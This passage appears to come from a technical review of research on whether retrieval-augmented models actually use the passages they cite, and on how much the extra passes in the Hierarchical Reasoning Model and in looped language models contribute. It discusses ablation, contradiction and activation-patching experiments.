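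A complete system can score well while depending little on its sources. In *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models*, Carragher, Jha and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about pictures and supplied either the correct pictures or random wrong ones. With the wrong pictures, GPT-4o kept 32% of its accuracy, while a model fine-tuned on the task kept 82%. They treat the 82% as a sign of memorisation. But the answers were yes or no, colours, shapes and numbers, so a fine-tuned model could also do well by learning which answers are common. Some of the supposedly wrong pictures may also have contained the answer, because the source labels were imperfect.

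### Planting words in an uncited passage

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. Ordinary checks test only whether the document supports the statement. If a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany from what it learned in training, then finds and cites a passage that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalization.

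To look for it, they used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite sources. They collected its answers to Natural Questions, copied a cited phrase of two to four tokens from each answer, and added it to the end of another document. Then they asked the question again. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

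The largest figure comes from one model, one dataset and one kind of edit, but later work has cited it more broadly. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for example, presents it as a finding about current RAG systems in general.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with tighter controls in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model five passages per question and required exactly one citation at the end of each sentence. From each sentence they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and added them to a passage that the sentence had not cited. In one case, the model had answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though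 the Ledger article was still among the passages.

This happened for 52 of 371 claims from Natural Questions, or 14.0%. The rates were 9.1% and 14.8% on two other datasets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one based on web pages. Several differences could explain why these rates are so far below 57%. Khan and Bhuyan used another model and counted every claim, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the answer. They also allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to displace the original one. Command R+ could cite several documents, so it could add another without dropping the first.

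### The control that exposes a false rate

A raw count of citations to the altered passage includes any that the model would have made anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate in a control run without the planted words:

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control}).$$

The table below shows their results for the Qwen model on Natural Questions. The stricter count includes only answers that cite the altered passage for the same claim as before. The looser count includes answers that cite it anywhere.

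| Passage that receives the words | Count | Planted | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but uncited | same claim | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 |
| Taken from another question | same claim | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 |
| Already cited for another sentence | anywhere | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 |
| Already cited for another sentence | same claim | 13.0% | 0% | +13.0 |

For an uncited passage, the control has to be zero, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the model, which always picked its most probable token, repeats its original answer. In the third row, the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited, so the control is 100%. Planting the words made the model cite these passages less often, with raw rates of 79–90% across the four datasets under the looser count. Someone could easily report those raw rates as widespread post-rationalization.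 The stricter count does show a real effect in the same answers.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. On Natural Questions, the agents' citations moved in 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of cases. None of the agents was measurably more faithful than the original model on any dataset, and one was 3 points worse on the web pages. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. The lack of a measurable improvement is unsurprising, because an agent with the right answer still receives its full reward when its citation is wrong. However, the researchers gave the agents fixed passages and turned off their searching, so the agents might cite differently when they choose their own sources.

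### What a moved citation shows

The altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it may be following an instruction to cite text that contains the claim. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies. Either way, a moved citation shows that the citation marker follows surface wording, but not that the model ignored the documents when it worked out the answer, because the test changes where the marker goes and not the answer itself.

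Suppose three models all place citations by matching words. The first reads the actor's name in the Ledger article and has no memory of it. The second also reads the name there, but could recall it if necessary. The third answers from memory. Three tests would give the following results.

| What the researcher does | Reads, cannot recall | Reads, could recall | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
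| Plants four words in another passage | citation moves | citation moves | citation moves |
| Deletes every passage that names the actor | no answer | Heath Ledger | Heath Ledger |
| Changes the name to "Tom Marsh" in every passage | Tom Marsh | Tom Marsh | Heath Ledger |

Planting cannot tell these models apart. Deletion identifies only the model that needs the passage, and contradiction separates the other two. Wallat and colleagues had listed a version of the contradiction test as a requirement for faithful citation, in which changing the relevant information in a cited document should change the statement or the evidence behind it. They tested a different requirement, that adding irrelevant information should not change the citation.

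Deletion is nevertheless the usual way to score a document's influence. *The Deterministic Horizon*, for example, scores a document by how much the probability of a claim falls without that document. This method misses influence when more than one passage supports the same answer. If two passages both name Ledger, both can score near zero because deleting one leaves the other.

### Changing the facts in the passages

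Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran the contradiction test in *Cited but Unused*. They took numbers, mostly dates, that appeared in both a model's answer and its passages. They replaced each with a false number throughout the passages and asked the question again. They counted a claim as coming from the passages if the new answer contained the false number, and from memory if it kept the original. They discarded answers that gave both numbers or neither.

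In five Qwen2.5 models, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% in the largest (14 billion). It was 15.7% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose citations Khan and Bhuyan had moved, kept the original number in 35 of 426 cases (8.2%). Its answer changed with the passages in the other 391, so this model was mostly using its documents even though its citations are easy to move.

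The models still cited passages for claims they made from memory. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did so for all 35 of these claims, and the four models with 3 billion parameters or more each did so for at least 89%. The researchers had removed the original number from every passage, so none of the cited passages contained the claimed number.

An automatic checker that estimates whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at finding these cases. No passage in the test agreed with the number the model remembered, so the checker apparently failed to detect the mismatch. Abbas and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so any check for support will pass. That is plausible in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result.

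The measured rates depend on whether the passages' titles are altered and on how far the dates are moved. An earlier version of the method altered the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the heading "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to have answered from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share from memory was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. A model may not use an implausible date from a passage it would otherwise have relied on, so large changes probably overstate its normal reliance on memory.

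In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the false number and the true one, and wrote that the source seemed wrong. The test had not allowed for such answers, which neither "passage" nor "memory" adequately describes.

Contradiction shows only which source a model follows when its memory and the passages disagree, and in ordinary use they usually agree. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the 426 claims, yet it adopted the false number in 191 of those 220. So knowing a fact is weak evidence that a model answered from memory. *MemoReason* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reasoning questions about documents. Models did worse when the documents described fictitious entities instead of familiar ones, but their wrong answers were rarely the remembered facts.

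Abbas and colleagues then used their labels to grade tests that take less work to run. They measured how often a test ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory above a randomly chosen claim from the passages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models. The best methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. But on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of these methods fell to 0.65 for facts the model already knew, where the test is most needed. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the method is better at detecting what a model knows than what it uses.

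### How one model places the marker

van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside a model for the cause of its citations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, they asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, and told it to cite the supplied document only if it used it. Each question came once with a document that answered it and once with an unrelated document of the same form. They then used activation patching between the two runs and measured how much of the difference in the model's preference for citing each patch accounted for. The preference is the logit of the opening bracket of a citation minus the logit of a full stop.

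One of the strongest effects came from the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but the model's internal state at that word differs depending on whether the document also mentions Uganda. Copying this state from one run to the other was enough to restore or prevent the citation. Many parts of the middle layers also contributed. Disrupting a single attention operation there could remove more than 60% of the preference for citing, while restoring one usually recovered only 10–30%. Several of these parts therefore seem to be necessary, and none sufficient alone.

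The state at the answer word was not among the most decisive, though Van Dort and Heuss had expected it to be central if the citation depended on how the model produced the answer. They suggest that the model instead places the marker by a separate shortcut, such as matching names, while it works out the answer. Further evidence is that strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers.

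The choice of documents may account for part of this result. An unrelated document such as "Lima is the capital of Peru" differs from the Uganda document in both country and capital, so patching may have identified the parts that handle the country. A document that mentions Uganda but doesn't name its capital would be a better comparison. If the model still cited it, matching the country's name would be enough to trigger a citation. The components may also not be specific to citing. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened them on harder questions with several documents, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%. The study did not trace how the model produces its answers, so it doesn't show how much answering and citing rely on the same parts.

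An experiment that combines planting with contradiction could test whether the model cites the document its answer came from. A researcher would plant in the cartoon summary words that leave out the actor's name, such as "plays the Joker in", and change "Heath Ledger" to "Tom Marsh" only in the Ledger article. If the model then answered "Tom Marsh" and cited the cartoon summary, the citation would be wrong, because the name could only have come from the Ledger article.

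## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: two modules and an outer loop

Adapters, memory tables and retrieved passages give a model information. Designers also add parts meant to give it more steps of computation, so that a small network can work on a problem for longer. A well-known example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a puzzle-solving network with 27 million parameters that the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence presented in June 2025. Its designers credited its success to two modules that work at different speeds. Later experiments traced most of the success to other parts of the system, although the trained network uses the states of both modules.

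### How the model works

HRM receives a puzzle as a grid and outputs the whole solved grid at once. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe two modules, each a transformer of four layers. The low-level module $f_L$ should do fast, detailed work, and the high-level module $f_H$ should plan slowly. Each module keeps a state, with one vector for every position in the input. If $\tilde x$ is the encoded puzzle, the states at step $i$ are

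$$z_L^i = f_L\big(z_L^{i-1},\, z_H^{i-1},\, \tilde x\big), \qquad z_H^i = \begin{cases} f_H\big(z_H^{i-1},\, z_L^i\big) & \text{if } i \text{ is a multiple of } T \\ z_H^{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the published model, $T$ is 2 and one pass has four steps. The modules therefore run in the order low, low, high, low, low, high, for a total of 24 layers. An output layer then computes the answer from the high-level state alone.

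An outer loop repeats this pass up to 16 times, and each pass starts from the states the previous one left. During training, the program checks the answer after every pass and immediately adjusts the parameters. It treats the incoming states as fixed, so the gradient doesn't reach back into earlier passes. A small extra output, the halting signal, estimates from the high-level state whether stopping now or continuing is more likely to end in a correct answer. If stopping looks better, training moves on to another puzzle.

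The best-known test of HRM is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each task has two or three example pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated rule is applied, and a solver gets two attempts at applying the rule to a new grid. Each task also has an identifier with its own learned vector. HRM receives this vector with the new grid, but not the example pairs, so training on those pairs has to put the rule into the vector and the network's weights. Each task comes in up to 1,000 altered versions, with rotated grids or exchanged colours, and each version has its own identifier. HRM answers all the versions, and the two most common answers become its two attempts.

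### The claim for the hierarchy

Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary recurrent networks settle too early, so further steps change nothing. In HRM, each update of the high-level state gives the low-level module a new problem to settle on an answer to, which should keep the computation going. They compare this arrangement to the one in the brain.

HRM scored 40.3% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which others often report as 41%. A transformer of the same size scored 21%. But HRM added both the hierarchy and the outer loop with its halting signal, so this comparison can't show which of them produced the gain.

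Wang and colleagues also measured how many dimensions each state's activity occupies, using the participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the state's principal directions. In an HRM trained on Sudoku, the ratio was 90 for the high-level state and 30 for the low-level state, while in an untrained network both were near 41. Training had therefore made the two states differ in dimensionality, as we would expect if the modules formed a hierarchy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational.

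### The ARC Prize tests

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, did its own test of the model. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, first reports a score of 32% on 100 hidden tasks. The drop from 41% is on the high side of normal variation, but ARC Prize saw no sign of severe overfitting, which could have pushed the score to 10% or less.

ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of about 27 million parameters and kept the training, outer loop, identifiers and voting the same. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. The two were level with a single pass. HRM led when both used more passes, but its lead shrank as the number of passes grew.

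The outer loop mattered much more. Adding a second pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the single-pass score.

The hierarchy's remaining advantage of up to 5 points may come partly from extra computation. An 8-layer transformer has about as many parameters as HRM's two 4-layer modules, but it applies 8 layers per pass while HRM applies 24. ARC Prize matched the models' parameters but not their computation, and it names this as a possible cause of the difference. However, more computation per pass did not always help, since HRM did worse when ARC Prize either raised or lowered the number of low-level and high-level steps from the published setting. A transformer that ran three times per pass would be a fairer control because it would also apply 24 layers.

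### A loop that does most of its work in training

The doubling combines two effects, because the models with more passes had more of them both in training and at run time. ARC Prize separated the effects by training a model with up to 16 passes and then running it with fewer. If $S(a, b)$ is the score of a model trained with up to $a$ passes and run with $b$, the whole gain splits into two parts:

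$$S(16,16) - S(1,1) = \underbrace{\big[S(16,1) - S(1,1)\big]}_{\text{use in training}} + \underbrace{\big[S(16,16) - S(16,1)\big]}_{\text{use at run time}}.$$

Training with many passes raised the score of a single pass by more than 15 points. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports ARC Prize's scores as 19% without the loop and 39% with it, a gain of about 20 points. Using the loop in training therefore accounts for at least three-quarters of the gain, and the later passes at run time account for less than 5 points.

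An engineer who trained an HRM without the outer loop would lose about half the score, even though a fixed-checkpoint ablation that cut a finished HRM to one pass would suggest that the loop hardly matters. The removable memory step that Aquino-Michaels studied was also more useful during training than afterward.

ARC Prize did not test why the loop helps training. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) compares the method to the training of image generators that turn noise into a picture in very few steps. Every pass, from the first to the last, learns to go straight from its current state to the final answer. Another possibility is that the changing states act as extra training data, because the network trains on each puzzle from many starting points.

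How much the later passes matter at run time depends on the task. Wang and colleagues found that raising the limit on passes after training helped with Sudoku but brought minimal gains on ARC-AGI. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for its own related model. Mazes fall in between. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) reports that HRM drew a valid path in 24.7% of mazes after one pass, 88.7% after two and about 93% after the last.

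Even on Sudoku, the loop may not refine answers as its designers intended. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that the average error falls smoothly from pass to pass, but the error on a single hard puzzle usually stays flat for many passes and then drops abruptly to zero. The average looks smooth because these drops happen at different times on different puzzles. On some puzzles, the state settled on a wrong answer and stayed there. HRM could even fail on puzzles with one empty cell, and it kept its answers stable on only about 75% of very easy puzzles. Ren and Liu conclude that the loop mainly gives the network more guesses. In support, they raised accuracy from 55.0% to 96.9% by adding easier training puzzles and combining guesses from altered inputs and several saved versions of the model.

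The halting signal also has its effect during training. Ge and colleagues point out that the released program doesn't use the signal at test time and nearly always runs the maximum number of passes, although Wang and colleagues present it as a way to spend more computation on harder problems. When Ge and colleagues let the signal stop the model, accuracy was no better than when the model ran every pass. During training, the signal keeps the average below two passes per Sudoku puzzle, so the network trains on more puzzles in the same time. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that accuracy fell significantly when her simplified version of HRM trained without early stopping, probably because it spent too long on the same examples.

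### Learning the rules before the test

HRM normally trains on the example pairs of 960 tasks. These include the 400 evaluation tasks, although the answers to their test grids stay hidden. ARC Prize trained a copy on the examples from those 400 tasks alone. That copy scored 31%, compared with 41% for the model trained on all 960 tasks.

So HRM kept about three-quarters of its score when it trained only on the evaluation tasks. ARC Prize concludes that HRM mostly learns each rule by gradient descent on that task's own examples. At run time, the modules then apply a rule that training has already found, which is a smaller job than the reasoning their designers intended. The 10-point drop suggests that other tasks help somewhat, and the 400 evaluation tasks may also have helped one another. Training a separate model for each task would remove that help, but ARC Prize did not run this experiment.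 The closest comparison is CompressARC, the network from *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, which trains on one puzzle at a time. ARC Prize (2025) gives its score as 20%, with only 76,000 parameters.

Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, count 27.3 million parameters in HRM's network and another 448.7 million in its table of identifier vectors. The usual figure of 27 million therefore leaves out 94% of the trained parameters, though the model uses only one identifier vector for each version of a puzzle.

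### Versions without two modules

Several researchers have removed the split between the modules. Ge and colleagues trained a single 8-layer module in place of HRM's two. It matched or slightly outperformed HRM on Sudoku, and training took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one 2-layer network for both jobs. She interprets the high-level state as the current draft of the answer and the low-level state as working notes. The network receives the puzzle when it updates the notes but not when it updates the draft. Because both roles use the same weights, any difference between them must come from the inputs and states, as *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) points out. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1. On hard Sudoku puzzles, its best version scored 87.4%, compared with 55.0%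 for HRM. She also retrained that version with one change at a time.

| Version of TRM | Hard Sudoku puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One network, two states | 87.4% |
| Two networks, two states | 82.4% |
| One network, seven states | 77.6% |
| One network, one state | 71.9% |
| One network, two states, HRM's shortened gradient | 56.5% |

The word "hierarchy" in HRM covers both a second network and a second state. TRM did better without the second network but worse without the second state. Restoring HRM's shortened gradient, which passes the training signal through only the last two module updates instead of a full cycle, hurt performance most.

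The version with two networks had twice as many parameters and only 1,000 original puzzles to learn from, so overfitting may explain why it did worse. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared shared and separate modules with equal parameter counts. Shared modules did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and the Game of Life simulation, and there was almost no difference on arithmetic. So a model can get good results without separate modules, and using them doesn't reliably hurt. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise attributes the gains of such models on ARC-AGI mainly to repeated use of the same layers and to the network's nonlinear parts.

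### An audit of the Tiny Recursive Model

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a trained copy of TRM released by ARC Prize. With one unaltered version of each puzzle and no voting, the model solved 29.25% of the 400 tasks. Voting over 1,000 altered versions raised this to 40.00%, a gain of 10.75 points that did not come from longer computation on any one version.

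They also read out an answer after each step of the recursion, again with voting. The score was 38.25% after the first step and 40.50% after the fourth, and further steps did not change it. The first step reached 94.4% of the final score, which agrees with ARC Prize's finding that repetition matters less at run time than in training.

Finally, they kept the grids and the voting but gave each puzzle the wrong identifier. Accuracy fell to zero, both with one fixed "blank" identifier and with random identifiers from other puzzles. Unlike a zero ablation, this test used vectors that the network had been trained on, so unfamiliar values probably didn't cause the drop. The result follows from the design, because the identifier is the model's only source of information about which rule to apply. The audit states that the evaluation identifiers were absent from training, but that conflicts with ARC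 Prize's description of HRM's training. It is also hard to reconcile with the result, because an untrained vector could not carry information about the rule.

Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that an identifier retrieves a stored program for its task, which the network then runs. Their test doesn't establish this, since they recorded only whether the answer was right. If the idea is correct, the network should apply another puzzle's rule to a grid when given that puzzle's identifier.

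### Replaceable modules that the trained network still uses

ARC Prize replaced HRM with a transformer and retrained it, which shows that the hierarchy is replaceable but not whether a trained HRM ignores it. Rodrigues and Kang tested both retrained models and fixed checkpoints on Sudoku. They trained a transformer that repeats its layers but keeps only one state. It solved 51.4% of 500 puzzles, slightly more than HRM, while a transformer without repetition solved almost none. The 51.4% comes from the best of several saved versions, and the others solved between 25% and 34%, so this is weak evidence that the transformer beats HRM. But repetition clearly mattered far more than the second state.

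They then altered the states of the released HRM, which normally filled in 81.8% of Sudoku cells correctly. Setting either the high-level or the low-level state to zero at every pass lowered its accuracy by 19.3 points, to about the level of the transformer without repetition (60–62%). The trained HRM therefore depends on both states, although a network with one state can match it.

Other interventions showed that the two states have different roles. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the high-level state with one from another puzzle, the output shifted towards that puzzle and even overwrote some of the digits given at the start. Doing this at the last pass lowered cell accuracy from 78.3% to 11.6%, about the one-in-nine rate at which two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree. The same swap with the low-level state lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Freezing the low-level state early on also had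 a negligible effect, while freezing the high-level state lowered accuracy by up to 9.1 points.

On Sudoku, then, the high-level state carries the solution, which fits Jolicoeur-Martineau's reading of it as a draft. The low-level state has to be present, but its exact content seems to matter little from one pass to the next, perhaps because the network rebuilds it during each pass. Replacing it with another puzzle's low-level state at every pass would test whether the content matters at all.

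Probes did not reveal this difference. Rodrigues and Kang could use probes on either state to predict with about 88% accuracy whether a digit broke a Sudoku rule. But removing the directions that the probes had found did no more harm than removing random directions.

The two modules' roles changed in mazes. Setting the low-level state to zero at every pass lowered the share of valid paths by 8.5 percentage points, and doing so at a single pass never lowered it by more than 4.5. But inserting the low-level state from another maze at any single pass from the fourth on lowered the share by 43 to 56 points. Inserting another maze's high-level state had little effect until the final pass, where it reduced the share by 26 points.

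An engineer who had only zeroed the low-level state would have concluded that the model barely uses it in mazes. A likely explanation is that the low-level module can rebuild a zeroed state from the maze and the high-level state, whereas a state from another maze carries a wrong route into the rest of the network. The inserted state might also do harm simply because it doesn't fit the rest of the run. Rodrigues and Kang counted only the valid paths that remained, so a further check would be to see whether the faulty paths follow the other maze's route.

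## Looped language models: whether extra passes add anything

HRM repeats its layers over a puzzle grid. A looped language model does the same with text, running some of its layers several times before it predicts the next token. In its simplest form,

$$h^{(r+1)} = F\big(h^{(r)}\big), \qquad r = 0, \dots, R-1,$$

where $h^{(r)}$ holds the hidden states after $r$ passes and $F$ is the repeated block of layers. The block has the same parameters on every pass, so extra passes add computation without making the model larger. Four layers run eight times give an effective depth of 32.

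The two best-known examples repeat different parts of the network. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two ordinary layers encode the text, a core of four layers repeats, and two more ordinary layers (the coda) turn the result into a prediction. The core's state $h$ starts as random numbers, and every pass updates it using the encoded text $e$, so $h^{(r+1)} = F(h^{(r)}, e)$. Training used a random number of passes, 32 on average, and scored only the prediction after the last pass. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes Ouro, which repeats its whole stack of layers. The version with 2.6 billion parameters runs 48 layers four times, and its training scored the prediction after every pass.

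In both models, the loop is designed to let the model reason more before it answers. This reasoning should happen in the hidden states rather than in words. Unlike models with continuous thoughts, looped models should do this without feeding vectors back as extra tokens. Geiping and colleagues expected hard tasks to benefit from more passes than easy ones. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* reports that Ouro matches ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters, and attributes this to using knowledge better rather than having more of it.

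### Where accuracy stops rising

The simplest test is to change the number of passes a trained model makes. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran Huginn on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and told it to give only the final answer, so that any reasoning had to happen inside the loop.

| Passes | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 3.1% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.6% |

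Accuracy stopped rising at about 16 passes. When Huginn could write out its reasoning, it solved 24.9% of the problems, or 38.1% with a more lenient check of the answers. For these problems, the loop was a poor substitute for written steps. But because Huginn solved only 5% of them without written steps, it is hard to measure what the loop contributes.

Huginn does better on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, gives its accuracy as 58.5% with 8 passes, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32. Going from 16 to 32 passes adds only half a point and nearly halves the speed. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also compared 16 passes with 32 in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, and none of their seven multiple-choice scores changed by as much as half a point. On a programming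 test of 164 problems, the model solved five more with 32 passes in one set of runs and one more in another.

Huginn uses its early passes, but the later ones add little on these tests. The early gain may overstate how much the loop contributes, because training rarely used as few as 4 or 8 passes. Stopping that early gives the coda inputs unlike those it usually received in training, much as a zero ablation does.

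Liu and colleagues also found a way to do without many of the later passes. They took each token's score after the first pass, $z_1$, and after the last, $z_R$, and moved the final score further in the same direction:

$$z' = z_R + \omega\,(z_R - z_1),$$

where $\omega$ sets the size of the extra step. With all four passes, this raised the score of a version of Ouro trained to reason in writing from 61.9% to 73.3% on competition maths problems. With half the usual passes, adjusted models matched or beat unadjusted models that ran the full number. The passes therefore do move predictions in a useful direction, but a simple extrapolation can often replace the second half of them.

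### Reading out an answer after each pass

If a loop reasons step by step, intermediate results should appear before the final answer. Researchers often look for them with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an unfinished hidden state and lists the highest-scoring tokens.

Lu and colleagues tried this on questions such as $2 \times 3 + 1$, where the 6 should appear before the 7. They used 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose results were single digits. Both numbers rose quickly through the ranking during the first few passes, with no clear delay between them. In most examples, the two changed places around the sixth pass, which might mean that the model was revising its answer. Lu and colleagues concluded that they had little evidence of step-by-step reasoning but could not rule it out.

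The paper's own checks show why. After the core's fourth layer, the logit lens produced unrelated words such as "unity" and "friendships", but sending the same hidden state through the coda first gave digits as the top tokens. After the core's first layer, the logit lens gave digits, while the coda route gave words like "answer". If a readout finds nothing, it may be the wrong one for that layer. Huginn could also have done both sums within a single pass, since the core has four layers, in which case comparing passes would not reveal the order of the sums.

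Readouts are more reliable in Ouro, because its training made the state at the end of each pass readable by the output layer. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found that the top token after the third pass matched the final one for 92% of tokens in ordinary text. They also examined the states within each pass, using a lens that estimates how a small change in a hidden state would affect a later one. When Ouro was asked for the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", its states pointed to boots and footwear in the first pass and to Italy in the second. On an easier question, "Paris" was the top answer after one pass, while the answer to 47 plus 38 did not settle until the fourth. These are single examples, but they fit the idea that harder questions need more passes.

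A readable answer can still give a false picture of how the model works. When Wang and Reid asked Huginn for the capital of the country famous for sushi, they could read "Tokyo" from the second or third pass through to the sixteenth, as if the model had computed the answer once and stored it. To test this, they replaced the encoded text $e$ partway through the loop with that of a prompt that differed in one word. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when they made the swap at the twelfth of 16 passes. The new answer came close to the top of the ranking within about four passes.

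Huginn therefore recomputed the answer on every pass, and the last few passes were enough to produce a new one. The swap used only three pairs of simple prompts, and the earlier passes may have helped with the words the prompts shared. Still, it is hard to see what most of the 16 passes contributed to these answers.

### Looped layers and separate layers

Even if a finished model uses its loop, a model with separate layers might do better for the same computation. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis tested this in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) by training 116 small models, all with an effective depth of 20 layers. Two layers at each end ran once. The 16 in between were either separate layers or a block of 8, 4 or 2 layers that ran 2, 4 or 8 times respectively. Models of the same width therefore did nearly the same computation per token but had different numbers of parameters.

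They fitted one formula to the prediction loss $L$ of every model:

$$L = E + A\,\big(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}}\big)^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}.$$

Here $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters that run once, $N_{\text{rec}}$ the number in the repeated block, $r$ the number of passes and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants, and the important one is $\varphi$. If it were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four separate blocks, and if it were 0, the extra passes would add nothing.

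The estimate was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Four passes are worth $4^{0.46} \approx 1.9$ separate blocks, and eight are worth about 2.6. The first pass is worth a whole block, each of the next three adds about 0.3 of a block, and each of the four after that adds less than 0.2. Schwethelm and colleagues summarise this as roughly half a block per pass, an average that includes the first pass. In one of their examples, a looped model with 410 million parameters predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

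How much a pass adds also depends on training. Huginn's training saved computation by sending the training signal back through only the last eight passes, a shortened gradient like HRM's. When Schwethelm and colleagues sent it through only the second half of the passes, $\varphi$ fell to 0.38. The models' loss still improved because the saved computation was used to train on more text, so the loss alone did not show that each pass had become less useful. Giving the model two parallel streams between passes raised $\varphi$ to 0.65.

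The loop's designers care about reasoning, however, which loss on web text does not measure. On maths problems, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models of this size, and they consider the question unresolved. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) provides some evidence for looping from larger training runs. As Le and colleagues report its results, a 12-layer block run twice scored 34.3 on maths problems, compared with 29.3 for 24 separate layers, although it was worse at predicting text. But blocks of 8, 6 and 4 layers, looped to the same effective depth, scored 0.9 points below, 0.5 above and 4.5 below the ordinary model. Because the results are so uneven, the five-point advantage is only modest evidence that looping helps reasoning.

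### Hidden states that settle into a cycle

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the hidden states of four looped models over 128 passes on maths problems, measuring how far each state was from its final position. In Huginn and two of the others, the state soon stopped changing from one pass to the next. It still changed from layer to layer within a pass, so the model kept repeating the same cycle. In the fourth model, Ouro, the state kept drifting.

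They also found that each pass tends to repeat the stages an ordinary transformer goes through once. Some layers mix information between tokens, the middle layers hold the most useful summary of the text, and the last layers prepare the next token. In Ouro, which has no separate output layers, the early layers of a later pass undo some of the previous pass's preparation. Huginn's mixing stages did not resemble those of any ordinary model they examined, but its summary of the text kept improving for about ten passes.

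A state that has settled may mean that the computation is finished, or that the loop was idle for most of the time. Two small loops illustrate the problem. Each should find the square root of a number $x$:

$$h \leftarrow \tfrac12\Big(h + \frac{x}{h}\Big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h \leftarrow \sqrt{x}.$$

For $x = 2$ and a start at 1, the loop on the left gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142, and then hardly changes. Each of its first three passes improves the answer. The loop on the right reaches the answer in one pass and then repeats it. By the tenth pass, both states have stopped changing and both answers are right. A loop can also settle on a wrong answer, as Ren and Liu found in HRM.

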